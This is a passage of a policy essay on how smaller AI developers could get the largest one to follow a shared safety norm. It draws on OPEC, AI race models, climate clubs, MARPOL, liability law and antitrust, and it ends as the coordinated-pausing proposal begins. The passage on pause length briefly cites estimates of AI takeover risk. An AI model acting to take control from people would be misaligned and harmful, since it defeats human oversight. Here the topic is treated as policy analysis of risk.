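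Saudi Arabia stands out more for its spare capacity, the oil it could produce but doesn't. The National's *Abu Dhabi’s oil breakaway from Opec in charts* (2026) put this at nearly 4.9 million barrels a day, though the figure dates from when the Iran war was keeping much Gulf oil off the market. A producer with spare capacity can raise output quickly to punish others, but it has to leave expensive equipment idle.

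There is good evidence that Saudi Arabia bears much of the burden of production cuts for the other members. Semafor's opinion column *The UAE’s OPEC exit is no surprise* (2026) noted that it has repeatedly taken the largest share of voluntary cuts to make up for members such as Iraq and Kazakhstan that exceeded their quotas. The column also noted that in 2020 the group cut its output by nearly 10 million barrels a day within weeks. The Saudi cuts fit Olson's claim that small members exploit large ones.

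In the early 1980s, Saudi Arabia cut its oil output deeply to support the price while other OPEC members exceeded their quotas. In late 1985 it gave up and began producing more to win back market share, and the price collapsed the following year. Its warning to the others was credible because holding up the price almost alone had become too expensive.

Other evidence suggests that OPEC as an organisation achieves little. The political scientist Jeff Colgan found that its members consistently exceed their quotas. In a critique for the Council on Foreign Relations, Michael Levi agreed with Colgan that this is weak evidence, because the group can set quotas low enough to allow for cheating. Levi was more persuaded by Colgan's finding that quotas predict very little of the month-to-month variation in what members produce. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called OPEC "more a political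 club than an effective oil cartel", noting that in May 2023, six months after one large cut took effect, the oil price was still falling, to around $75 a barrel. But the price might have fallen further without the cut.

As Levi stressed, Colgan did not deny that Saudi Arabia has market power of its own. If Colgan is right, much of what people attribute to OPEC is due to Saudi Arabia, and the other members would have little effect on prices without it. Nobody has been able to test this directly, because Saudi Arabia has never left OPEC.

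The closest thing to a test began on 1 May 2026, when the United Arab Emirates left OPEC. According to The National's *No more quotas* (2026), the country could produce 4.85 million barrels a day, but its quota was 3.4 million. Outside the group, it can add up to 1.45 million. To keep the price where it was, the remaining members would have to cut output by the same amount. If Saudi Arabia did this alone, it would give up about 14 percent of its December target.

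The UAE's departure hardly moved the market, but the war had closed the Strait of Hormuz, so the UAE couldn't export much more oil anyway. The effect on the remaining members was clearer. According to Daily Sabah's *7 OPEC+ nations skip to mention any 2027 quotas after meeting* (2026), Iraq warned that it too might leave if its quota didn't rise, while the United States, which has no quota, kept gaining market share. Iraq and Kazakhstan also said estimates of their production capacity were too low. The group uses these estimates in setting quotas, so members have a reason to claim or build more capacity than they are allowed to use. On 29 November, OPEC+ put off its decision on 2027 output until June 2027, or earlier if the market allows, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ delays output decision amid shipping cost concerns* (2026).

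AI developers could face a similar problem. Under a limit on training, they might keep buying chips to be ready when the limit ends. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals published in August 2026, warned that computing power left unused under an international agreement could make progress extremely fast if the agreement collapsed.

The comparison with oil has two limits. A cartel cuts output to raise its members' profits, and Saudi Arabia gains the most from a higher price because it sells the most oil. The largest AI developer has no comparable reason to value safety more than the others do. Oil left in the ground can also be sold later, whereas an AI developer that falls behind may never regain its lead, so a leader in AI risks more by holding back than a leader in oil does.

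### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this kind of competition as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* measures the teams' enmity. When *e* is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

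Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a little less than *s* − *d*. It will do this if *s* − *d* is more than *s*(1 − *e*), its payoff from letting the leader win, where *e* is enmity. The leader can therefore choose a safety level up to *d*/*e* before the follower would want to overtake it. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, that level is only 20 percent. A lead of 0.3 would raise it to 60 percent, and if enmity were 0.1, the original lead would be enough for complete safety.

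Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger can increase with more teams, more enmity and, more surprisingly, more information about the teams' skill. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take more risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms are more likely to hold back if they can observe each other's progress quickly. Those firms can respond to what they see, whereas teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level only once. It may therefore help developers to see whether others are following a norm, even if it does not help them to know exactly how close the race is.

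In the model, suppose A is ahead of everyone else by 0.1 and the others commit to complete safety. A can then choose complete safety too and still win. The race had been pushing A towards a safety level of 20 percent, so A benefits greatly from the others' restraint and would mind losing it. But the others would also suffer if they started racing again, because they get 0.5 when A wins with complete safety and only 0.1 when it wins at 20 percent. A therefore has little reason to believe them if they threaten to abandon the norm.

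If the leader alone commits to complete safety and has one follower, 0.1 behind, that follower can win with a safety level just under 90 percent. Two equally skilled followers must also beat each other. Neither has a lead over the other, so the formula gives a safety level of zero, and a disaster is certain. A pause by four developers out of five therefore differs greatly from a pause by one, because it leaves the fifth with no one to race.

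These conclusions depend on A wanting safety. Teams in the model cut safety only to win, so they use any slack to be more careful. Real developers might use it to launch products, save money or extend their lead.

### How long a pause lasts

Favaro and Clark argued that a pause by one laboratory would mainly change who was in front. They assumed that the others would continue at much the same speed, but they might not if they depend on the leaders' work. Followers can train their own models on the output of a leader's models (distillation), learn from published or leaked methods, or steal the models outright.

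AI Futures Project argued that the United States should slow its own developers even if China does not agree to do the same, because American companies would then have weaker models for Chinese companies to distil and less worth stealing. It estimated that the American lead was about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped.

The two figures imply that Chinese developers would move at a third to two-thirds of the frontier's usual speed if they had to rely on their own work. A follower that is *L* months behind and moves at a fraction *r* of the frontier's usual speed catches up with a stopped leader after *L*/*r* months. For example, a follower six months behind and moving at half the usual speed would take twelve months.

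Followers elsewhere may be closer to the leader. A commenter on *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal for a conditional pledge by AI employees, compared scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability when GPT-5.5 Pro was the leading model. Meta trailed by 5 points and xAI by 6, while the index was rising by nearly 14 points a year. Allowing for the age of their models, the commenter put both companies two to five months behind and concluded that a year-long pause would need xAI's staff to take part. This is a rough estimate based on public models that have since been replaced. Epoch AI found that no lead since GPT-4's has lasted much more than three months, which roughly indicates the usual gap between the leader and its closest rival.

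| Who carries on | How far behind the leaders | Draws level at the frontier's usual speed | Draws level at half that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The closest rival | 0–3 months | 0–3 months | 0–6 months |
| Meta or xAI | 2–5 months | 2–5 months | 4–10 months |
| Chinese developers | 4–8 months | 4–8 months | 8–16 months |

Leaders can sustain a slowdown for longer than a complete pause before followers catch up. Suppose the leaders are six months ahead and continue at half speed. A follower at the usual speed would catch up after 12 months. Suppose instead that followers would drop to half speed if the leaders stopped, and that their speed rises steadily with the leaders' speed. With the leaders at half speed, followers would move at three-quarters of the usual speed, gain only a quarter of a month each month, and catch up after 24 months.

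These extra months are available only if followers have nobody else to copy. AI Futures Project assumed that the US government would apply the limits to every American developer, although it thought an agreement among companies might be enough for some of its proposals. If one American company paused while the others continued, Chinese developers could distil the others' models, and the pause would save little. The same is true if four developers hold back while the fifth continues with models as good as theirs. However, if the developer that stays out has the most chips but weaker models, it is itself a follower, and the others' restraint would leave it with less to copy.

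Security also affects how much a leader gains by racing ahead. AI Futures Project judged that American companies were far from able to keep out a determined state. If so, rivals may steal each new model soon after the leader builds it. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead later, when the models are more dangerous. This is a possibility rather than a measured effect, and AI Futures Project acknowledged that slowing down early might just reduce the lead.

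Whether a year would be enough depends on how developers use it. As an example, AI Futures Project supposed that going from AI that fully automates programming to AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental work would take 18 months at full speed. It put the risk of an AI takeover at 75 percent in that case, and at about 40 percent if regulation slowed progress as much as possible while keeping the United States ahead. On these estimates, which are its own judgement, a delay of a few months could matter even if followers eventually caught up.

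The leaders can also resume development before anyone overtakes them. If they are six months ahead and followers progress at half their speed, a six-month pause uses up three months of the lead and leaves three. The closer a careless rival is, the sooner the leaders must decide whether to resume, and a leader that is level with its closest rival will fall behind if it pauses while the rival continues.

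## How a small group can make joining worthwhile for the largest developer

So far the four smaller developers have had only their own restraint to bargain with. At a cost of 14, A expects them to follow the norm even if it doesn't join, so it stays out and gets 15 instead of 11. To bring A in, they have to make up that difference of 4, either by rewarding A for joining or by reducing what it gets by staying out.

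### What the outsider cannot replace

*Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) argued that power is a property of a relationship, not of a person or group. One party has power over another to the extent that the other depends on it. A party is more dependent the more it wants what the other controls, and less dependent the more easily it can get the same thing elsewhere. Emerson's example was two children who have only each other to play with. If a third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them, that child needs the original playmate less and will gradually dominate them.

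By this account, four developers with 60 percent of the work may have no power over A, and a chip supplier that develops no AI may have a lot.

Suppose the four run a members-only service worth 10 to A. If excluded, A loses the value of the service or the price of building an equivalent, whichever is lower. If joining costs A 14, this loss has to exceed 4 for A to join. A would therefore stay out if it could build an equivalent for 3, but join if the equivalent cost 6.

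The four can use this lever while following the norm themselves, so it works even when their threat to drop the norm is not credible. But the service would also have to keep the smaller developers from leaving. Once all five follow the norm, A would gain 4 by leaving, B or C would gain 9, and D or E would gain 11.5, because a small developer gives up as much as A by following the norm but loses less safety by leaving.

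Emerson described four ways to correct an unequal relationship. The weaker party can want less, find other sources, increase the stronger party's interest in the relationship, or cut off its alternatives by forming a coalition. Increasing its interest often means giving it status, since many people value status highly and giving it requires little sacrifice. B, C, D and E could offer A the chair of the body that writes the norm. They would have to act together to cut off A's alternatives, because A loses nothing if B privately supplies what C, D and E refuse.

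### Climate clubs

Economists have studied exclusion most closely in climate policy. Nordhaus (2015) proposed a climate club whose members would keep their carbon prices at or above an agreed level and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff penalises countries for staying out, so it does not vary with the carbon released in producing each good. He tested the idea in a model of 15 regions, each of which joins only if it gains.

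In one example, the agreed carbon price is $25 a ton, all other high-income countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. The table shows the net benefit to the United States in billions of dollars a year.

| Tariff on non-members | US joins | US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff, joining raises American spending on emission cuts by $11.6 billion but prevents only another $3.4 billion of climate damage to the country. A 4 percent tariff costs the United States $15.6 billion if it stays out, which is reason enough to join. As a member, it would also gain $36.7 billion from tariffs on the remaining outsiders.

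Members have good reason to carry out this threat. In the model, if the United States adds a 1 percent tariff on Chinese goods, its own income rises by 0.1 percent and China's falls by 0.018 percent. Club members therefore gain by punishing outsiders, unlike developers that lose 14 by dropping a norm. This assumes, as Nordhaus does, that outsiders don't retaliate.

He ran the model with four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates, from 0 to 10 percent. Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the prices. At a price of $25, a tariff of 3 percent captured the whole gain from cooperation, and at $50, a tariff of 5 percent captured nearly all of it. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff didn't bring everyone in, and with medium tariffs the average carbon price across the world was lower than when the club asked for only $50. Most countries preferred to pay the tariff, which was a light penalty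 because so few members charged it.

Much therefore depends on whether the founders can hurt outsiders before anyone else has joined. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) compares different founders in a model where outsiders do retaliate. If the European Union and the United States start the club, every other country joins at a carbon price of up to $53 a ton, and global emissions fall by 18.6 percent. If China is also a founder, the price can rise to $89 and the reduction to 28 percent, about two-thirds of what the best global policy would achieve. In the model, the EU could even bring in every other country by itself, but the reduction would be only a third of what the best global policy would achieve.

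In the model, a club can start without China, the largest emitter in the data with 27 percent of the world total, and still bring it in. The EU and the United States produced only 29 percent of emissions but 46 percent of the world's economic output, and exporters everywhere depended on customers there. Close trading partners such as Canada and Turkey join early, which makes the penalty heavier for countries still deciding. The model also assumes that leaving a larger club harms a country's reputation more, so it may overstate the club's stability.

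The penalty has to end when a country joins. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour also examined ordinary carbon border taxes, which charge imports for their carbon content but offer a foreign government no reward for changing its policy. These achieved only 3.4 percent of what global cooperation could.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, write that even in theory, linking trade to a public good creates a coordination game at best. Everyone may join if they expect the others to, but the club may also never form.

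### The Montreal Protocol's trade bans

The Montreal Protocol shows that a club can start. Twenty-four countries negotiated it in 1987, and every member of the United Nations eventually ratified it, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. The protocol required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later exports to them. *Earth stewardship*, a paper on environmental policy, attributes the treaty's success partly to the threat to restrict trade.

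Members had reason to carry out that threat, because the bans kept production from moving to countries without limits and coming back as imports. Each new member also closed another market to the countries still outside.

Besides the bans, the parties offered money as an inducement. In 1990 they agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes, and China and India joined within about two years. It is hard to say how much of the later growth in membership came from the threat of the bans and how much from the money. As Barrett argued, most industrial countries would have wanted to phase out the chemicals anyway, so their membership is weak evidence that either inducement worked.

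### What AI developers could withhold

AI developers cannot impose tariffs, but they could withhold the results of their joint work from a developer that refuses the norm. Competition law limits what rivals may agree to withhold. The table shows only how much A would miss each good, without accounting for those limits.

| Withheld from A | What A could use instead | What excluding A costs the members |
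|---|---|---|
| Pooled reports of incidents | Its own incidents | They lose A's reports |
| Shared safety evaluations | Its own tests, or a hired evaluator's | They can't compare A's models with theirs |
| A safety certificate | A rival certificate | Little, unless buyers accept the rival |
| Joint security work | Its own security staff, or government help | Thieves may find it easier to steal A's models |

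Pooled incident reports are worth least to A, the largest developer and the one the group most needs to persuade. Suppose each developer has incidents in proportion to its share of the work. By joining the pool, A would see 2.5 times as many incidents as it does alone, while E would see ten times as many. A therefore depends on the others less than they depend on it, because it gains less from pooling and they would lose 40 percent of the reports if it stayed out.

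Evaluations are also easy to replace if A only wants to find faults in its own models. A can't produce an independent judgement that its models are safe by itself, but it may be able to buy one from an evaluator outside the group. Withholding security work is a poor threat, because anyone who stole a dangerous model from A could use it against everybody.

A certificate looks like the most promising of the four options. A could design its own, but it can't force customers and insurers to trust it. If large buyers accept only the group's certificate, A loses sales by refusing the norm, but the certificate is worth almost nothing if buyers don't care about it. Because the power comes from the buyers, the group may do better by recruiting a few of A's largest customers than by recruiting another small developer.

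States can withhold advanced chips, which are much harder to replace. The Technical Governance Team at MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues that a treaty could work without universal membership if its members controlled these chips and the factories that make them. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest features. Members would deny chips to outsiders and ban imports of outsiders' AI services, while countries that joined could use the members' computing clusters for approved purposes. The outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

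This approach could plausibly work if many countries stayed out, but not if the largest ones did. The MIRI team treats the United States and China as necessary members, along with countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands that control parts of the supply chain. It also concedes that a single careless project outside the coalition could undo everyone else's caution.

AI developers lack this control over chips, because most of them buy from the same supply chain. Google is a partial exception, since it rents computing power to other companies. A coalition that included Google might be able to put pressure on an outsider that depended on Google's data centres. If Google were the outsider, the others could not pressure it in this way.

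### Tankers and tipping

A group that controls nothing the outsider needs may still succeed if each new follower makes the norm more attractive to the rest. Barrett's main example of this tipping effect in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) is the oil tanker standard in MARPOL, the international convention on pollution from ships.

The National Research Council's *Tanker Spills* (1991) describes how tankers once rinsed their tanks with water, dumped the rinse water at sea and used the same tanks to carry seawater as ballast. Early treaties limited how much oil a ship could discharge. But a captain far from shore could ignore the limit with little risk of being noticed, and doing so saved the owners money.

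MARPOL also required large new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, so that ballast water no longer mixed with oil. A port inspector can easily see whether a ship has these tanks, and a country can turn away ships without them. Owners want their tankers to be able to enter as many ports as possible, so each country that adopts the standard gives all owners another reason to comply, including those whose own governments haven't joined.

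Barrett pointed out that separate tanks were not the cheapest way to reduce pollution. A discharge limit was better in principle because it let each owner choose how to meet it. But owners had little reason to cheat on the tank standard once enough ports required it. In his lecture slides on climate agreements, Barrett (2016) drew the general lesson that the international system is very bad at enforcement but very good at coordination, so negotiators should use it for coordination.

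The United States, a major oil importer, also helped bring about the tanker standard by threatening to impose its own requirements on ships entering its ports. Small countries with little trade might not have been able to start the process.

*Tipping Climate Negotiations* (2011), by Geoffrey Heal and Howard Kunreuther, defines a tipping set as a group whose switch to the better equilibrium makes it worthwhile for everyone else to follow. The group does not need to pay or punish anyone.

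The five developers can have a tipping set too. Suppose again that the norm costs 14. This time, each point of development that already follows it makes following worth an extra 0.16 to every other developer that does so. Customers might begin to ask for it, for instance, or suppliers might design their tools around it. Outsiders don't get this extra benefit. A gains 10 in safety from its own restraint, so it needs another 4 to break even, which it gets once the others following the norm hold 25 points. The smaller developers gain less from their own restraint and need more company:

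| Developer | Follows the norm once the others following it hold |
|---|---|
| A | 25 points |
| B or C | 56.25 points |
| D or E | about 72 points |

If B and D go first, they hold 30 points, and A joins. The three then hold 70 points, which is enough for C to join, and E follows. B loses 4.9 and D loses 3.3 at the start, but once everyone has joined, B gets 23.8 and D gets 25.4. Two developers with 30 percent of the work can therefore bring in the largest without threatening it.

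This depends on how strong the extra benefit is. If it were 0.1 instead of 0.16, B would follow only if the others held 90 points, but they hold 80. All five will keep following the norm only if the benefit is at least about 0.128. A could also introduce a competing standard, and its 40 points might attract followers sooner than the 30 that B and D hold together.

### Experiments on tipping

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues studied how a minority can overturn a convention. People in online groups of 20 to 30 were repeatedly paired up to name a picture, and earned money when their answers matched. After each group had settled on a name, the researchers added people who always used a different one. Most of the others usually switched to the new name if the added people made up about a quarter or more of the group, but the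 convention generally survived if they made up less.

With 30 percent of the work, B and D would be above that level, but the experiment tells us little about their case. It counted people, not market shares, and no participant was larger than the others. More importantly, the new name was no harder to use than the old one and participants wanted only to match their partners, so nobody could gain by free riding. The result is better evidence about how developers might change a reporting format than about how they might slow down training.

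In *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (2017), Barrett and Dannenberg studied a choice closer to the one between a discharge limit and separate tanks. Players chose between two ways to provide a public good. A prisoner's dilemma offered the highest possible payoff but gave everyone a reason to free ride, while a tipping game had a lower maximum payoff but gave each player a reason to contribute if enough others did. Groups did better in the tipping game, but many chose the prisoner's dilemma for its higher potential payoff. Developers could make the same mistake by insisting on an ideal norm that nobody has reason to follow, when they could choose a weaker one that each would want to follow if enough others did.

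### When a safety norm is like a convention

A safety norm works like a convention if the developers face a stag hunt over it, because the only difficulty is then getting the norm started. In a prisoner's dilemma, early followers just give the largest developer more to free ride on.

A shared format for reporting incidents is probably a convention, because it becomes more useful to each developer as more of them use it, and A gains little from using a different one. The same may be true of shared methods for testing models, or of a security standard that many customers require. Limits on training remain a dilemma, because A gains most from ignoring them when everybody else complies. Longer testing before release could be either, depending on whether customers prefer a well-tested model or a new one.

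Developers can sometimes turn a dilemma into something closer to a convention by changing what the norm requires. MARPOL did this when it added a requirement for separate ballast tanks to its rules about dumping. An AI norm could require data centres to have equipment that records how much computing power each training run uses. Buyers and governments could check for this equipment more easily than they could monitor training, and manufacturers might include it in every machine if enough customers wanted it. Separate ballast tanks leave a tanker with little reason to dump oily ballast, but the recording equipment would only make an agreement about training easier to verify. A developer that installed it could still train a dangerous model.

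### How a few firms can raise the legal standard

A voluntary practice can also put pressure on an outsider through the courts. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a storm sank two of the barges. Other tugs had heard the forecast on the radio and taken shelter, but neither of these tugs had a working receiver. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner of the two tugs liable.

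Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the appeal decision, said that only one tug company had equipped its fleet with radios, although the trial judge had found the practice almost universal. He still ruled against the owner, because good receivers were cheap and fairly reliable, and a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. What most companies do is evidence of reasonable care, but courts can demand more. One company's practice can help a court see that a precaution is affordable and works.

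In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford expected voluntary AI commitments to work similarly. If several companies adopt a precaution and experts endorse it, a court may treat it as best practice before every company has adopted it. Wildeford cited an analysis of how existing negligence law might apply to AI, for example if a developer's carelessness let its system create a destructive computer worm.

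In the five-developer example, A gains 4 by refusing the norm. If refusing also added a 2 percent chance of paying 250 in damages, the expected cost of 5 would exceed that gain, and A would do better to join. The other four could increase this pressure by publishing what their precautions cost and how well they work, so that A could not plausibly claim those precautions were impractical.

Liability has serious gaps, however. Someone must first be harmed, then show that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm. A company can't pay more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to worry about damage beyond that amount. Wildeford also warned that people may not get a chance to learn from the first major AI disaster. A developer that expects courts to hold it to its own best practices may hesitate to adopt them. These problems make negligence law more useful against moderate harms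 than against the worst ones.

### Asking for a law that binds the outsider

The group can also ask legislators to make the norm compulsory, as Amodei has done for some safety measures. At a cost of 14, a law that made all five follow the norm would leave the four better off by 40 in total and A worse off by only 4, so they have far more reason to lobby for it than A has to lobby against it. However, each of the four may leave the lobbying to the others, while A would have to lobby alone.

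Wildeford noted that voluntary practices have often come before regulation. Early airlines developed safety practices through their own associations that later became the basis for official rules. When several companies already follow a practice, legislators have evidence that it is workable. Turning voluntary practices into law works well when a technology changes slowly, but AI may change faster than legislators can act. A national law also doesn't bind developers in other countries, so it can solve the problem only if it covers A and the other important developers.

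Critics of such laws often call them regulatory capture. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries commonly obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A company that asks for expensive safety rules may mainly want to burden its competitors.

The five-developer example gives this objection some support. A fixed cost of 14 is 0.35 per point of development for A, 1.4 for E, and 7 for a newcomer with 2 points. A law that imposes the same cost on everyone is therefore easiest on the largest developer and hardest on companies that haven't yet grown. Even if the other four sincerely want to restrain A, they might write a rule that protects all five from a sixth developer.

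One reply is that a self-interested proposal can still be a good one. B, C, D and E may want the law because A is free riding on them, and that is a fair complaint if their restraint makes everyone safer. Their case is stronger if they already follow the norm, since this shows they are willing to accept its burdens. But a company may also volunteer for a rule that is a small burden for it and a large one for its rivals, so its willingness to comply doesn't prove that the proposal is good.

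Legislators should pay more attention to the rule's details than to its supporters' motives. They can require a level of safety and let each developer decide how to reach it, so the group can't make its own method compulsory. They can also base the obligations on how dangerous a system is, so that a small company with harmless products spends little on compliance. Critics may still object that the law keeps out competitors, because a small company with a dangerous system would have to comply in full. That objection is weaker, because under the weakest-link rule, exempting small developers could make the law useless.

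### Lighter duties for the largest developer

If exclusion and the law don't bring A in, the group can make the norm easier for it. Bourany (2024) found that a larger climate club is possible only with a lower carbon tax. Iverson (2024) proposed asking less only of reluctant countries. The United States and the EU would form the first tier of a club, and other countries would have to charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price or face tariffs. When the first tier raises its price, the minimum for other countries rises too, which gives first-tier members more reason to set a high price. In Iverson's model, this achieves about a third of the best global reduction in emissions, or four and a half times as much as countries achieve without coordination.

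Concessions of this kind can work even when the group has little leverage. Suppose that exclusion from the group's services would leave A only 3 worse off. Before counting exclusion, following the full norm would leave A 4 worse off than staying out, so it refuses. If A had to comply only 70 percent, with its burden and contribution reduced in proportion, that loss would fall to 2.8 and A would join. The norm would then cover 88 points instead of 60, and the other four would get 8 each instead of 1. They may resent giving the largest developer the lightest duties, but they would be better off than if they insisted on equal treatment.

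### Paying the largest developer to join

The group could also pay A to join. Any payment between the 4 that A loses by joining and the 40 that the others gain would leave everyone better off. Because this range is wide, A could hold out for much more than the 4 it loses, and B might start to demand payment too. But paying D to join the other four would not be worthwhile, because D would need more than 11.5, while its 10 points of restraint are worth only 2.5 to each of the others, or 10 in total.

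A payment gets A to join but doesn't stop the others from leaving afterwards. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes a fund whose refunds give countries a reason to reduce emissions and remain members. AI developers could each deposit 14 in a fund run by an outsider and get it back only if they kept following the norm. Suppose the four pay A a total of 5, leaving each of the four with 9.75. If D left, it would get 22.5 from the others' restraint but lose its deposit and end up with 8.5, so it would stay. The deposit only deters developers that have paid it, so D could still refuse to sign.

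Developers may be more willing to exchange resources than money. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026), a theoretical preprint from June, proposes a voluntary matchmaker that would help AI companies share computing power, data and some technical discoveries. These deals would speed up AI development and so add to the danger. The matchmaker would therefore charge a fee equal to the expected harm from the extra speed (a Pigouvian tax) and spend the money on AI safety research.

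A company would use the matchmaker if the fee were lower than both the gain from the deal and the cost of arranging it directly. For example, suppose A's AI programme is worth 400 and B's is worth 200, and a deal creates a gain of 10 percent of their combined value, or 60. If they split the gain and a fee of 20 equally, each ends up with 20. If arranging the deal themselves would cost 70, each would lose 5 by doing so.

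Access to these deals could then give the group leverage over A. If the others refused to deal with A, A would lose 20. B would lose only 10, because it could still make a smaller deal with C, whose programme is also worth 200. In Kapelko's model, the prospect of losing future deals also keeps companies from bypassing the matchmaker once it has found them a partner.

Kapelko showed that the matchmaker can eventually remove the pressure to release unsafe systems if the research it funds improves safety without making AI more capable. If too much of that research also advances capabilities, arranging more deals doesn't help, and the scheme may do more harm than good. Even in the favourable case, when safety research starts from a low level, doubling the number of deals shortens the wait only by a factor of about 1.4. Kapelko acknowledged that there is no agreed way to calculate the fee and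 that government AI programmes could ignore the matchmaker.

Kapelko also assumed, without data, that large companies would gain far more from these deals than they would pay in fees. If so, even a developer that cares nothing about safety would have a reason to take part. But it would be paying for other people's safety research while developing AI faster than before. To restrain A, the group would have to offer the deals only to developers that follow the norm. A would then weigh the value of the deals against what it would lose by slowing down.

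## What companies and employees may lawfully refuse together

Most of these levers require the smaller developers to agree on what they will do or withhold. In the United States, such an agreement can be illegal even if it makes everyone safer. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. A developer that slows down without any understanding with a rival doesn't violate Section 1.

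The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state governments and private parties can all sue over an illegal agreement. Private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses. At a cost of 16, each of the five developers gains 9 if all of them follow the norm. If signing also brought a 5 percent chance of paying 200 in damages, the expected penalty of 10 would exceed that gain, and none would sign.

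### How courts judge a joint pause

Courts use two main tests for agreements between competitors. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Under the per se rule, it condemns the agreement without considering any justification. The per se rule normally applies to competitors who fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that a joint pause could count as an output restriction, because the developers would be agreeing to build and release fewer models.

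Developers might lose under the rule of reason too. An engineers' association banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence as an attack on the Sherman Act. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) concludes that courts may refuse to consider the argument that competition is too dangerous for a particular industry. Felstead thinks they might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the developers.

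A joint threat to abandon a norm raises a separate antitrust problem. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers, accusing them of holding back pollution controls, partly by agreeing not to install them before an agreed date. The carmakers settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Suppose B, C, D and E agree that none of them will test its models for longer unless A does too. Unlike the carmakers, they want more safety, but each has still promised its rivals not to offer a safer product on its own, as the carmakers did.

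The law therefore obstructs an agreement in the case where the four most need one. Each can decide for itself to drop the norm at a cost of 16, but at a cost of 14 their threat is believable only if they commit in advance to carrying it out. If they do so by contract with each other, the contract is evidence against them.

### Agreements without a contract

Competitors can break Section 1 without signing anything. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain had written to eight film distributors to demand limits on cheap showings of their films, and every letter named all eight. The distributors went along with the main demands. The Supreme Court held that competitors can conspire by knowingly accepting an invitation to take part in a common plan. But in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court held that plaintiffs must allege more than that companies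 behaved alike.

A public offer to slow down if others do falls between these two cases. Each developer decides on its own to put conditional clauses in its safety policy, but if a rival publicly accepts such an offer, it looks more like an agreement. Developers also increase their legal risk when they reassure each other. Felstead pointed out that the commitments, notifications, verification and penalties that make a pause work also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

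### Whether a smaller group is safer

A group without A has less bargaining power, but it also faces less legal risk for group boycotts, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with someone. *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) concerned a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers that had expelled a member without a hearing. The Supreme Court refused to apply the per se rule because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something its members' rivals needed to compete.

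By that standard, small developers run little legal risk if they deny an outsider a service it can easily replace. The risk grows if the outsider can't compete without the service, which is also when exclusion would give the developers leverage.

A small market share does not protect a group that restricts output. In 1983, about 100 lawyers in Washington who regularly defended poor clients stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. An appeals court required the FTC to prove that the lawyers had market power, but in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC didn't have to, and that the lawyers' political aims did not excuse them. Competitors may lobby together for a law, but these lawyers had withheld their services until they got one. The four developers may therefore lobby together for a law that binds A. If they jointly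 stopped releasing models until Congress passed it, they would be doing what the lawyers did.

For agreements that courts judge under the rule of reason, the participants' combined size matters again. Under guidelines from 2000, the federal agencies generally did not challenge collaborations whose participants together had no more than 20 percent of the market. If shares of frontier development were market shares, D and E would be the only pair within that limit, and they would fall well short of the 56 percent a coalition needs to be viable at a cost of 14. Raising the limit to 25 percent, as the International Center for Law & Economics proposed for joint research in 2026, would not allow any other combination of the five developers to qualify.

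Small developers also take on more liability when they join with large ones. In an antitrust case, a court can make any one member of a conspiracy pay all the damages, which are triple the losses, and that member has no right to recover a share from the others. If customers of all five developers lost $100 million, E could owe $300 million, although most of those customers never paid E anything. Leaving A out would reduce that sum but would not make an illegal agreement legal.

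### The coordinated pausing scheme

Alaga and Schuett worked out the best-known plan for a joint pause in 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws in software or designing biological weapons.
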